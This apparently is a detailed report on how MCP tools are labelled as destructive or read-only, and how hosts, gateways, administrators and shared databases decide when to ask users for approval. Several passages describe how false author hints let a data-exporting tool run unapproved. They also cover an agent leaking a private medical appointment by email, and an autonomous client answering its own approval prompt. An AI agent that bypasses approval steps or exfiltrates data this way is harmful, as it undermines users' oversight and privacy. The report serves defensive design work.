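Majeed and colleagues arrived at 37.2 percent by looking for an approval step in the code, while Yao and colleagues checked whether the step is on by default and found that eight of their 25 applications (32 percent) prompt under fixed rules. For example, Majeed and colleagues describe the chat application 5ire as asking before each call and letting the user answer "always", "never" or "once", but Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. The two teams may have read different versions. Even so, the share of applications that ask a new user for approval is probably below 37.2 percent.

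### What better defaults would achieve, and where labels would help

Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if hosts changed their defaults. For each of the 269 destructive tools in their sample, they worked out whether each host would require a person to approve the call. They did the same for the tools that their search program had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be, which shows how many extra prompts a stricter rule would cause. The following results give each of the 25 applications equal weight.

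| Default | Destructive tools: runs with no approval step | Flagged but non-destructive tools: user is asked |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts as they are | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host can relay a server's own question to the user | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the server declares the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 82.6% |

Relaying servers' questions helps little because few servers send any. Prompting by default removes most of the unapproved calls, but it also produces two and a half times as many prompts for flagged tools that do no lasting harm.

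Better labels alone would do almost nothing about the 60.7 percent. Those calls run because 16 of the 25 applications have no approval step for a label to trigger. If every host prompted for every call, no destructive tool would run unapproved, but users would also be asked about every harmless one. Relying on the servers' hints instead is a poor trade, because it saves about 17 percent of the prompts for harmless flagged tools and lets 5.4 percent of the destructive pairs through.

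Host-assigned labels could improve both figures. The remaining 5.4 percent comes from destructive tools with hints that make them look safe, and a host maker who has examined such a tool can require a prompt despite the hint. A fix that takes less work, which Yao and colleagues mention, is to skip the prompt only for tools declared read-only. This would catch destructive tools that their authors wrongly label non-destructive, but it would cause more prompts. Neither fix is likely to reduce the 5.4 percent to zero.

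There is more room to reduce the 82.6 percent. Most of these prompts would appear because the server's author had written no reassuring hint, and a host maker could supply the missing label. If host makers correctly cleared half of the pairs that would prompt, the share would fall to about 41 percent, not far above today's 32.5 percent, with no loss of protection. The benefit in daily use could be larger, because the figure covers only tools that the search program flagged as potentially dangerous, and the same rule would also trigger prompts for harmless unlabeled tools such as weather lookups.

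A host maker's mistakes also do the most damage when it clears tools, because a wrong "safe" label removes a prompt that the user needed. If host makers wrongly cleared 5 percent of the destructive tools that would otherwise trigger a prompt, the share of destructive tools that run without approval would rise from 5.4 to about 10 percent.

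## How do administrators label tools for their own organizations?

For its own staff, an organization can overrule both the server's author and the host maker. Its administrators usually do this in a gateway between hosts and servers or in the host's organization settings. They can decide which servers staff may connect to, write rules that use the servers' hints, such as "allow only read-only tools", and replace a hint with a label of their own.

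Only the last of these powers produces an administrator label. A company that approves the notes server and then allows every tool marked read-only still relies on the server's author to have labeled `export_note` correctly.

### Admitting a server

Docker makes software for running programs in isolated containers. Its *MCP access policies* have one set of rules for whether a developer may register a server with the gateway, and another for each later call. A registration rule can require both a name and an address, so that nobody can register a different server under the approved name.

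Servers that developers registered before a ban on registration keep working until an administrator also forbids their use. The rule forbidding use has to cover every name under which someone registered the server.

Admitting a server admits every tool on it. An administrator can narrow this with an *allowlist*, a list of the only tools that agents may use. Stacklok's *Customize tools* explains how to do this in ToolHive, the security company's open-source gateway. The administrator lists tool names under `toolsFilter`, and the gateway hides the rest. For the notes server, the list could contain just `search_notes`. The author's hints then don't affect which tools agents can call, and any tool the author adds later stays hidden. But if the administrator leaves the list empty, ToolHive exposes every tool.

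### Rules over the server's hints

An allowlist requires somebody to know every tool's name. In Stacklok's *Enforcing MCP tool annotation policies with Cedar*, the company argues that this doesn't scale to large deployments and recommends describing a class of safe tools instead. ToolHive administrators write such rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. The gateway applies them as follows:

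1. When the host requests the tool list, ToolHive forwards the request and stores the hints from the server's reply.
2. It removes the tools that this user may not call and passes the shortened list to the host.
3. When the host sends a call, ToolHive looks up the stored hints and evaluates the rules.
4. If any "forbid" rule matches, it refuses the call. Otherwise it forwards the call if a "permit" rule matches and refuses it if none does.

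The hints come only from the server's reply, so a malicious host can't get a destructive tool approved by adding a read-only hint to the call.

A rule has to check that a hint exists before reading it. In ToolHive, a tool has a `readOnlyHint` attribute only if the server sent one. Reading a missing attribute causes an error, which ToolHive treats as a refusal. Cedar's `has` operator checks for the attribute.

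If the only rule permits read-only tools, this test makes no visible difference, because no rule permits an unlabeled tool and ToolHive refuses it either way. The test matters when another rule permits the tool, such as one that lets senior engineers call everything. Without the test, a senior engineer's call to an unlabeled tool would cause an error, and ToolHive would refuse it even though the company meant to allow it.

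In a forbid rule, the same test can miss destructive tools that have no hints. Suppose a company permits every tool except those whose destructive hint is set to true. `delete_note` has no hints, so the forbid rule doesn't match and the deletion goes ahead. To reproduce MCP's cautious default, the administrator has to forbid every tool whose hints don't mark it as either read-only or non-destructive.

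Docker's gateway also uses Cedar, but according to Docker's *MCP policy reference*, it fills in missing hints with MCP's defaults, so an unlabeled tool counts as destructive. The rule that misses `delete_note` in ToolHive would block it in Docker. An administrator who copies a policy from Docker to ToolHive could lose that protection without any error message.

Cloud providers offer similar rules. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a policy that blocks every tool not marked read-only. All these rules rely on a tool's label, and none of them checks whether the label is true.

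### A policy for the notes server

The following ToolHive policy has one rule over the author's hints and one over a label that the company assigns.

```
// Rule 1: staff may call tools that their author declares read-only.
permit(principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when { resource has readOnlyHint && resource.readOnlyHint == true };

// Rule 2: nobody may call a tool that the company has labeled
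// as sending data out.
forbid(principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when { resource has sendsDataOut && resource.sendsDataOut == true };
```

`sendsDataOut` isn't part of MCP. The administrator invents it and attaches it to `export_note` in ToolHive's configuration, which accepts extra attributes for any tool.

| Tool | Author's hint | Rule 1 alone | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_notes` | Read-only | Runs | Runs |
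| `delete_note` | None | Refused | Refused |
| `export_note` | Read-only (false) | Runs | Refused |

The company's label needs a different name from the server's hints because, according to Stacklok's *Authorization policy reference*, those hints take precedence over configured attributes with the same name. An administrator's attempt to set `readOnlyHint` to false on `export_note` would therefore have no effect. Rule 2 works because, according to Stacklok's *Cedar policies*, every forbid rule takes priority over every permit rule. For a single tool, the administrator could instead forbid `export_note` by name, but one label-based rule can cover fifty tools.

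The policy still has two weaknesses, both caused by Rule 1. The company's label is attached to the name `export_note`, so if the author renames the tool `copy_note`, Rule 2 no longer matches and Rule 1 permits the call. The author could also add a false read-only hint to `delete_note`. ToolHive replaces all its stored hints whenever a new tool list arrives, according to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev, so Rule 1 would start permitting deletions without anyone at the company deciding to allow them.

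Stacklok presents this automatic coverage as an advantage because policies written today will apply to tools that don't exist yet. This saves work, but it allows each new tool based on its author's claims. A stricter company could drop Rule 1 and permit only tools that carry the company's own "reviewed" label. New and renamed tools would then stay blocked until someone reviewed them.

### Replacing the hint

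Rule 2 blocks `export_note` completely. If a company wants to let staff export notes after confirming each one, it can change the hint that the host receives so that the host shows a prompt.

Several gateways let administrators label tools. According to TrueFoundry's *MCP Tool Management*, an administrator opens a tool's settings and selects "None", "Read-only" or "Destructive". IBM's *Tool Annotations* describes how to edit all four hints on tools that its ContextForge gateway has discovered, and Speakeasy's *MCP tool annotations* describes the same kind of edit for its own gateway. ToolHive can override each hint separately, and Stacklok's *MCPToolConfig* explains that any hint the administrator doesn't set passes through from the server unchanged.

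Suppose a server labels `export_note` read-only, and an administrator marks it destructive in ToolHive without changing the other hints. The host then receives a tool labeled both destructive and read-only, which IBM advises against as contradictory. VS Code normally skips its prompt for read-only tools, so it might well skip it here. The administrator also has to set `readOnlyHint` to false, which would be easy to miss.

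An edited hint also works only in a host that uses hints. TrueFoundry says its setting is for clients that respect hints, and most of the open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues traced ignore them by default. Host settings avoid this problem because they directly control how the host treats a tool. For instance, an organization can set a connected service's tool to "Needs approval" in Anthropic's Claude rather than rely on the host to infer this from a hint.

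Docker's gateway can also request approval itself. An administrator marks a permit rule with `@requireApproval` and a reason. When a call matches the rule, the gateway sends the user a question through the host. If the host can't show the question, the gateway refuses the call.

Docker's prompt shows the tool's name and the administrator's reason, but not the call's inputs. For most tools, it is therefore less informative than an ordinary approval prompt. It could be more informative for `export_note`, because the only input is a note's number, and the administrator can give the reason as "copies this note to a server outside the company". Docker warns that an autonomous client can answer the prompt by itself, so it recommends a forbid rule for anything that must never run.

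### What administrators know that others don't

An administrator can settle questions that a server's author has to leave open, such as what counts as "external". If a company's wiki runs on its own network, the administrator can label the wiki internal and a public website external.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent could reduce prompts by asking for confirmation before emailing people outside the company but not before emailing colleagues. The paper's main example shows that internal emails aren't always safe, though. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to her calendar, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to her colleagues. A rule based only on whether the recipient is internal would let that email through,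 so the company also has to label the data.

Administrators also know which credentials a tool holds. Stacklok describes running the same GitHub server twice, with credentials for two different organizations, and renaming the tools so users can tell them apart. It suggests the same for production and test systems, with names such as `github_prod_create_pr` and `github_sandbox_create_pr`. Both copies have the same code and the same hints from the author. But a company could reasonably require approval in production and skip it in the test system, and no single label from the author could cover both cases. Credentials can also make a label unnecessary, since `delete_note` will fail if the company gives the notes server a read-only login.

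Some of what administrators know concerns the people and amounts involved in a call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule that lets only a user called John process refunds, up to a limit. The rule doesn't use hints. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500. The error is harmless here, but administrators can make mistakes too.

An administrator may also know which tools an agent will have at the same time. Model Context Protocol (2026) quotes a comment on Willison's newsletter that proposes labeling each part of his "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) and banning any chain of actions that combines all three. The notes server alone has all three. Rule 2 breaks up the combination by removing the export for every user at all times, because ToolHive's rules check each call separately,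 without taking into account what the agent has already read.

### What administrators can't see

The policy for the notes server depends on the administrator knowing about the upload. With a local server, someone at the company could discover it by testing the tool in a sandbox. With a remote server, the company has only the tool list that everyone else has, unless the vendor discloses more. The administrator may know how sensitive the notes are but not that `export_note` copies them elsewhere.

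TrueFoundry has a switch that lets agents use new tools as soon as a vendor adds them to a server. If the switch is off, the tools stay hidden until an administrator enables them. This works well for new tool names, but the gateway doesn't hide an existing tool when the vendor changes its code, because the change adds no new name.

Review also takes staff time, which grows with the number of tools a company examines. No published survey appears to report how many tools organizations review, how many hints they override or how often they revisit those decisions. The vendors' documentation shows that administrators can relabel tools, but not how many do. The closest thing to a case report describes one company's connection to Gmail.

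### One company's allowlist, with signed admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes how Metere's company, Enclawed, connected its agent to Google's Gmail server. The company didn't want the agent to have every tool the server might offer, such as one that deletes all messages. It wrote an allowlist of tools for reading and composing mail, including `search_threads` and `create_draft`, and its software blocks calls to any other tool before sending anything to Google.

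Metere combines the allowlist with a check on the server itself. The server publishes a short signed document stating who it is and how sensitive the data it may handle is, on a scale such as "public", "internal" and "confidential". Before the first tool call, the host checks that:

- the document describes an MCP server and has a signature
- the signer is on the company's list of trusted signers, and the signer's key has not expired
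- the company allows this signer to vouch for the stated level
- the signature matches the document's contents
- the stated level is high enough for the intended use
- the server's address is on the document's list, if it has one.

In the strict version of the software, the host refuses the connection if any check fails. The open version issues a warning and lets the host continue.

To test the design, Metere had a language model generate attacks. The software refused all 27,025 distinct tool names that the model invented to get around the allowlist, and all 14,378 forged documents. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the software accepts only exact matches for names, and the model had no trusted key with which to sign a forgery. A smaller set of attacks was more informative because it revealed that an earlier version didn't properly tie a document to a server's address,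 a flaw Metere then fixed.

The document doesn't describe what any tool does. If the notes server had a valid document and the company had put `export_note` on its allowlist, the upload would go ahead. Metere states that the system doesn't stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools or detect later changes to them, and that it assigns a level to the whole server rather than to each tool. Google's server doesn't publish such a document. Enclawed uses its own signed connector for Gmail and skips the check, so in the case that prompted the work, an ordinary allowlist provides the protection against dangerous tools.

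### Certifying the labels before a tool is connected

Doshi and colleagues propose checking the labels. They would replace MCP's optional hints with mandatory tags, in which the server would state at least what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A tag can also have the value "unsure".

A program outside the agent would intercept each call and compare the tags with the company's rules. The rules could block, require or automatically allow a sequence of actions, or ask the user to confirm it. For example, the program could block private data from flowing into a tool tagged as writing to an external system, and ask the user when a tag doesn't make clear whether the data is personal.

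This would handle the notes server well if its tags were accurate. The lease would be tagged as private and `export_note` as an external writer, so the program would block that combination but still let the agent export a public note. Rule 2 can't make this distinction because it bans the tool for all notes.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model of the calendar agent, using software that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the software quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and email the participants. However, the researchers assumed that the tags were correct. If the developer of `export_note` tagged it read-only, the program would not block it.

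For tools that a company builds itself, Doshi and colleagues expect the tags to be trustworthy in most cases. For outside tools, they suggest that companies use only trusted vendors or require certification of the labels before connecting a tool. They don't specify who would certify the labels, what evidence the certifier would need, or whether a new version would need a new certificate. They also hope that software will eventually be able to check some tags against a tool's code.

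Stacklok offers an early commercial version of this idea. It publishes a registry of servers whose origin it has verified, meaning that the program a customer runs matches the published source code. This doesn't establish that the hints are right, since a faithful copy of the notes server would include the false label. In an April post, Stacklok (2026) called checking hints against source code the "natural next step", though elsewhere in it the company described the check as already done. In May, it wrote that it was still extending its process to cover the accuracy of hints. A customer who wants to use those hints in a rule like Rule 1 should ask which servers' hints Stacklok has checked.

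## How would a shared label database work?

An organization that discovers the upload in `export_note` can protect its own staff, but every other organization has to discover it for itself. With a shared database, a third party would examine the tool once and publish a label, which any host could look up before deciding whether to prompt the user.

Besides the label, the host needs evidence that the labeler examined the same tool the user has installed and that the labeler can be trusted.

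### What a record contains

A usable record for `export_note` could look like this:

| Field | Example | What the host uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Server | `io.github.example/notes` | Finding the record |
| Version | 1.4.0 | Finding the record |
| Tool | `export_note` | Finding the record |
| Hashes | One of the tool's definition, one of the installed package | Checking that the labeler examined the same thing |
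| Label | Sends data out: yes. Deletes or overwrites data: no | Deciding whether to prompt |
| Labeler | A university security lab, with its digital signature | Deciding whether to believe the label |
| Method | Ran the tool in a sandbox with sample notes | Weighing it against other labels |
| Evidence | A log of the upload and the line of code that causes it | Letting others check the label |
| Date and expiry | 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027 | Ignoring old labels |

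The official MCP registry already gives servers stable names. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each name belongs to a GitHub account or a web domain, and only the owner can publish under that name. Publishers can't edit a version's description after publication, so an update needs a new version number.

Individual tools have no such identifier. JFrog's *Configure Tool Policies*, the guide to a commercial registry, gives this as the reason the registry's allow and deny lists match tool names against patterns. A label database could combine the server's registry name with the tool's name, but the label would stop matching whenever the author renamed the tool.

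A hash is a short code computed from a text or file, and changing a single character produces a different code. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* uses a hash of a tool's description and input schema to detect when a server swaps a harmless definition for a malicious one. That hash wouldn't change if the author rewrote only the code behind `export_note`, so the record above also has a hash of the package. Publishers already have to supply a package hash for one format, MCPB. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, the host checks this hash before installing the package, but the registry does not.

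Outsiders cannot hash the code on a remote server, so a record for a remote tool can be tied only to the tool's definition. A matching hash of the definition is weaker evidence that the label still holds, because the code may have changed.

The label field should list effects separately instead of giving one overall risk level. A law firm may worry most about notes leaving its network, while a student may care only about losing them, and neither could write a sensible rule from a single "high risk" rating. The record also has to describe what a tool can do with full permissions, because the labeler doesn't know whether a user has given the server a read-only login.

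A small open-source project, *Capability Classifier*, shows what the evidence field could contain. It tags each tool with capabilities such as reading files or reaching the network, and supports a tag with details such as the file and line number where the code opens a file. A programmer who doubts the tag can check that line. It also lists risky combinations of tools on the same server, such as one that reads files and another that can send data over the network.

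### What the host does with it

The host can do the lookup when it receives the server's tool list, so the user doesn't wait for it on every call. It would go through these steps:

1. It works out the server's registry name and version, and computes the hashes.
2. It searches its copy of the database for records about each tool. Downloading a copy is better than asking the database's operator each time, because every question would tell the operator which tools the user has.
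3. It discards expired records, records with a bad signature and records from labelers that the user or her company hasn't chosen to trust.
4. It compares the hashes and keeps the labels that match.
5. It applies its own rule for when to prompt.

Suppose the hashes match for both `search_notes` and `export_note`. The host runs searches without asking the user, because the lab found that the search tool made no changes and sent no data out. It asks the user before exporting a note, and it can include the lab's finding in the prompt: "This tool uploads the note to an outside address."

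The author then releases version 1.5.0, and the package hash no longer matches. The host should drop the reassuring label on `search_notes` and prompt the user until someone examines the new version. It makes sense to keep showing the old warning about `export_note`, marked as applying to an earlier version, since an unnecessary warning does less harm than a missing one. The same thing happens if the author only corrects a spelling mistake, because any edit changes the hash.

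Many tools will have no record in the database. The host then treats them like any other unlabeled tool, which under MCP's defaults means assuming they are destructive. It shouldn't treat the lack of a warning as a sign that a tool is safe, because a malicious author could always avoid a warning by publishing under a new name.

Conflicting records are harder to handle. Suppose a catalog labels `export_note` read-only and the university lab labels it as sending data out. The labels may apply to different versions of the tool, which the hashes would show. They may also be based on different definitions, since the catalog might count a tool as read-only whenever it leaves the user's notes unchanged.

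If the disagreement is real, the host can compare how the labels were produced. The lab observed an upload, which proves that the tool can send data out. The catalog's label is based on a definition that doesn't mention uploads, but the tool may still make them. The host should therefore use the lab's label, even if three other catalogs agree with the first. Their agreement adds little evidence because all four labels may be based on the same misleading description.

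When the methods don't settle which label to use, the safest rule is to take the more cautious one. But one careless labeler can then cause prompts for everybody, so users and companies need a way to stop using a labeler whose warnings are often wrong.

### An earlier attempt, for web pages

Most of this design dates from the 1990s, when the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, created the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) to help parents and others control which pages people could open. *PICS* (Resnick and Miller, 1996) describes a common label format that any filtering program could read. Its sample label gives a page scores of 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. The label also names the rating service, the label's author and the page, and gives the label's creation and expiry dates. A labeler could add a hash of the page and a digital signature.

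PICS supported labels from publishers and from outsiders. A publisher could put a label in the page or have the web server send it with the page. An outside organization could publish its labels through a *label bureau*, a separate database. The browser or filter would send the bureau a page's address and the name of a rating service, and receive that service's label. Resnick and Miller's example is the Simon Wiesenthal Center, which could label hate speech without cooperation from neo-Nazi groups. MCP's hints correspond to labels that a publisher puts in the page, but MCP has no standard equivalent of the bureau.

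Parents decided what a filter blocked by choosing the rating services and setting the limits, so a filter could block a page for an eight-year-old and allow it for a fifteen-year-old based on the same label. Each service could invent its own scales, so W3C adopted a standard way for services to describe them. A program could then display the scales to parents and interpret the labels.

Software companies took up PICS quickly. In early 1996, Microsoft, Netscape and several filter makers announced products that could read the labels. Jim Miller, who co-chaired the project, predicted that 80 percent of content providers would adopt the standard within two years, according to The Independent's *What's in it?*. In June 1998, W3C (1998) cited several products and rating services. But few web pages ever received labels, and W3C's successor to PICS is no longer under active development either.

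Unlabeled pages were probably one reason. A parent could block them all, which would have removed most of the web, or allow them all, which gave publishers no reason to write labels. Publishers also lacked a common set of scales. Resnick and Miller thought one would make publishers' labels more useful, but expected cultural differences to make agreement difficult. They left each rating service to decide how to fund itself, whether through donations, subscriptions or fees from the sites it labeled. PICS was also complicated enough that a filtering company devised a simpler alternative in 2010.

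A database of tool labels would be easier to start, because a host can still run an unlabeled tool after asking the user. Even a database covering only the 50 most popular servers would save their users some prompts. Resnick and Miller suggested a similar shortcut for the web, where a rating service could label the pages its subscribers asked about, since any group of users visits only a small share of all pages.

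PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway and a catalog of tool labels, does something like this. When someone searches for a server that isn't in the catalog, the company queues it for classification, according to its *MCP Risk Lookup*.

### What the official registry vouches for

The maintainers of the official MCP registry, a seemingly natural place for shared labels, have chosen not to judge servers. They confirm that a publisher controls the account or domain in the server's name. Everything else in the registry is "self-reported information", according to its launch announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025). A verified name on the notes server would show who published `export_note`, but not where the tool sends the notes.

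Under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but not buggy servers or ones with security vulnerabilities. They leave scanning to the package registries that host the code and to others who build on the catalog. Tadas Antanavicius, one of the registry's leads, told Socket, a software security company, that the project had deferred code scanning and defenses against malicious tool descriptions until after its first version. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* (April 2026) excludes ranking servers, or choosing between them for users, from the working group's scope.

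Other registries may add these judgments. A *subregistry* copies the official catalog, adds its own information and offers the result in the same format. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service*, publishers agree that others may add information to their entries and scan their code. The maintainers want host applications to read subregistries instead of the official registry.

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* gives a sample entry for an email server with such additions in a field named `_meta`. They are a user rating of 4.5, a count of 12,345 downloads and a security scan that found no vulnerabilities. All three describe the server as a whole, so a host couldn't use them to tell which of the server's tools send email and which only search the inbox.

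A subregistry could use the same field for a label record like the one above, since the format allows any custom data there, but the maintainers haven't defined a standard layout for tool labels. Each subregistry would have to invent its own, and a host would need separate code to read each one. PICS solved this problem for web pages with a common format.

### Databases of vulnerabilities

Several projects publish judgments about MCP servers, but most look for security flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists two community databases among its MCP resources: `audit-db` for security audit results and `vulnerability-db` for advisories. Its program `mcpserver-audit` examines a server and helps the user publish the findings in both databases, according to the program's catalog entry, Ecosyste.ms' *mcpserver-audit*.

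In April 2026, the Alliance also announced that its CSAI Foundation could assign CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities, to flaws in MCP servers (Dumbris, 2026, *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers*). Different databases can use these identifiers to refer to the same flaw. But a CVE identifier wouldn't help a host decide whether to prompt the user before running `delete_note`. Its author designed the tool to erase notes, so erasing them isn't a flaw to report, but a user still wants to be asked first.

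Scores based on flaws have the same limitation. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran code analyzers on 222 GitHub repositories of Python MCP servers. They matched the results to a standard list of software weaknesses and to known ways of attacking them. They then scored each repository's risk by how likely and serious the attacks were and how often each weakness appeared.

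They found at least one such weakness in 191 of the 222 repositories (86 percent), and most of the 222 scored "High" or "Very High". If a host prompted for every tool in those 191 repositories, users would see prompts almost everywhere, even for simple searches. The host would still run a well-written delete tool from one of the other 31 without a prompt.

MCPZoo, a research collection of MCP servers, is closer to what a label database needs because many of its servers can be run. The first release (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *MCPZoo*) had 90,146 servers, and the researchers had 14,206 of them running. Its public data gave each server's name, description, source, creator and a longer overview, but had no field for what individual tools do. Researchers who wanted access had to agree not to use the collection commercially and, in general, not to redistribute it. Those terms would stop a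 host maker from building the data into a product.

Chen, An and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking MCP Security* that more than 37,288 of the servers could be run by July 2026. They also released a public query interface for assessing the risk of MCP servers. Like the two community databases, it is meant for judging whole servers. Fewer than half of the scanner alerts they checked by hand were correct, which is a good reason for a label record to include the method and the evidence.

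MCPZoo's running servers may be more useful for labeling tools than its risk assessments are. A team could run the servers in a sandbox to test read-only labels and produce the kind of evidence in the sample record for `export_note`.

### Catalogs of what tools do

A few catalogs describe a server's ordinary effects instead of its flaws. *MCP Discovery and Audit*, a program from the security company APIsec, has a built-in list of known servers with a risk level for each. It rates servers "critical" if they have access to databases, cloud infrastructure or shell commands. This warns an administrator about a powerful server even if its code has no flaws, but a tool that reads one row of a database gets the same rating as one that deletes the whole table.

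PolicyLayer labels individual tools. It sorts them into five categories, which determine four levels of risk:

| Level | What the tools do | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Permanently delete or overwrite data, or move money | 58,816 |
| High | Run operations whose effects depend on the inputs, such as scripts, builds and notifications | 76,814 |
| Medium | Create or change data in a way that can be reversed | 228,845 |
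| Low | Only retrieve data | 585,445 |

These figures come from PolicyLayer's *MCP tool risk levels* and add up to about 950,000 tools, but the same page also gives a total of "515,000+" without explaining the difference. PolicyLayer's *What are MCP Tool Annotations?* still gives an older figure of more than 18,000. The catalog is large, but its size is uncertain.

Two labelers can also disagree without either making a mistake, because their categories differ. PolicyLayer bases its levels on whether an action can be reversed. Nobody can recall a notification once someone has read it, yet PolicyLayer rates notifications "high" rather than "critical". Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive. A host would have to translate between the two sets of labels before combining them.

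PolicyLayer's records contain much of the same information as the sample record for `export_note`. According to PolicyLayer, each server's record identifies the publisher with supporting evidence, lists every tool with its category and what it can reach, and includes a history of changes. The company automatically rescans a server when it detects a new version. It flags servers falsely presented as official, and publishers can dispute the flags. Anyone can read individual records on the website, but a host needs a paid license to get the full records through PolicyLayer's API.

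The main difference is in the evidence. The lab's log shows what a tool did, whereas PolicyLayer classifies a tool from its name, description and input schema, and quotes this definition in support of the label. PolicyLayer can fill in a missing label, because the name `delete_note` and an honest description are enough to show that the tool deletes something. It is much less likely to correct a false label. The definition of `export_note` mentions copying a note but not uploading it, so PolicyLayer would have only the server author's account to rely on.

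When a database publishes the evidence behind its labels, readers can spot where the labeler may have misread it. For example, PolicyLayer labels a tool named `policy_register` as "Write", meaning that it can create or change data. But the tool's description, printed in the same record, begins "View the central policy registry" and lists only ways of looking things up, so the label may well be wrong.

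## How accurate are labels assigned from outside?

An outside labeler can get a tool wrong because it misreads good evidence, as PolicyLayer may have done with `policy_register`, or because the evidence itself is misleading, as with the description of `export_note`. How much a labeler can find out about a tool depends on what it examines.

| What the labeler examines | What it learns about `export_note` | Where it can do this |
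|---|---|---|
| Name and description | The tool copies a note | Any server that shows its tool list |
| Source code | One line sends the copy to an outside address | Servers with available code |
| Behavior | The upload, if the test triggers it | Servers the labeler can run |

### How often documentation leaves something out

In their study of misleading descriptions, Li and colleagues compared the documentation of 10,240 MCP servers from three online marketplaces with the servers' code. Their program works in three stages:

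1. It traces which functions in the code call which others, and a language model summarizes what each chain of functions does.
2. A language model lists the features that the server's README and manifest files describe.
3. The program turns both lists into vectors (rows of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings) and looks for a described feature to match each feature in the code.

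A server's score is the share of its code features that have a match in its documentation. The program doesn't count features that the documentation describes but the code lacks, because these involve no behavior hidden from the user.

| Code features that the documentation mentions | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80% or more, but not all | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40–80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
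| Less than 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues treat the last two rows, which total 13.6 percent, as substantial mismatches. These mismatches were more common among popular servers, affecting 26 of the 105 with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, perhaps because larger projects have more features to document. They were also more common on MCP Market (22 percent) than on MCP World (11 percent).

The 13.6 percent isn't the error rate of a labeler who reads descriptions, because the score weights every undocumented feature equally, whether it formats a date or deletes a file. A server with ten features, one of them a secret upload, would score 90 percent and fall in the second row, which Li and colleagues consider acceptable. They also don't report how often their program's matches were correct.

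A README is also different from the tool list that a host receives. The documentation for `longport-mcp`, a server in the study that connects agents to a financial trading service, omits the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`. If the server offers these to agents under the same names, anyone who reads the tool list will see that they place and cancel trades. Another server, `zerops-mcp`, is more worrying because its documentation describes its GitHub access as read-only, but its code contains a function that changes user information. A labeler who relied on the documentation would mark the whole server read-only.

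### Labels from source code

A labeler who reads the code doesn't need to trust the author's account, but still has to interpret what the code does. When Yao and colleagues had two language models read the code of 366 possibly destructive tools, the models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89 percent of cases (*kappa* = 0.70).

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by luck. Suppose each model had ignored the code and called a random 75 percent of the tools destructive. Both would have said "destructive" for about 56 percent of the tools and "not destructive" for about 6 percent, so they would have agreed on 62.5 percent without reading anything. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the labelers actually achieved:

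kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these numbers, kappa is (0.89 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.71, very close to the reported figure. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Two models can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement with people matters more. In the human check described earlier, people and models agreed on 51 of 56 tools (kappa 0.75), and the models erred only on the side of caution. Such errors are better than the opposite kind for a host that uses labels to skip prompts.

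Only 12 of the 60 tools in the human check had been labeled harmless by the models, which is too few to show that the models never miss a destructive tool. Even if a fifth of all the tools they labeled harmless were really destructive, a random sample of 12 would contain none about 7 percent of the time.

The models did better on the more precise question of what kind of confirmation step a tool had, agreeing in 95 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.93. Yao and colleagues also tested them on 54 cases with known answers. For these, the researchers copied 23 repositories, changed the confirmation code or hints of 20 tools, left four others unchanged, and wrote 30 small servers of their own. Both models classified the protection correctly in every case, including some where the researchers had hidden the change in a helper function.

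This suggests that much of the disagreement about "destructive" comes from the definition, since the models can evidently follow code from one function to another. Whether renaming a project is hard to undo is a matter of judgment. A label database could reduce such disagreements by using narrower questions, such as "Does this tool delete stored data?"

### Labels from names and descriptions

Reading text takes much less work than reading code, and the easiest method is to look for telltale words. The search program that Yao and colleagues used relied largely on such words and missed most destructive tools. It never found some of them in the code, and of the 188 it did find in the 40 fully listed repositories, it flagged only 54 (29 percent). A host that automatically labels tools by the verbs in their names could easily make the same kind of mistake.

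Language models can use the whole description. A separate team, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, used three of them (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) to label 6,108 tools from two research collections. The models saw only each tool's name and description, and gave it one of five levels:

| Level | What the tool can do |
|---|---|
| 1, safe | Read without side effects or sensitive access |
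| 2, low | Make minor reversible changes or read personal data that isn't sensitive |
| 3, medium | Read sensitive data or make lasting changes |
| 4, high | Take irreversible actions, or use security controls or system permissions |
| 5, critical | Cause large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy |

If all three models gave the same level, the researchers kept it. If the answers differed by one level, the researchers used the median. They reviewed the remaining tools themselves.

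Agreement among the three models depended heavily on the quality of the descriptions. In Seal-Tools, which has standardized descriptions, the models gave identical answers for 84 percent of the tools. In UltraTool, where descriptions are often more abstract, they agreed on only 46 percent, and for 17 percent their answers were at least two levels apart.

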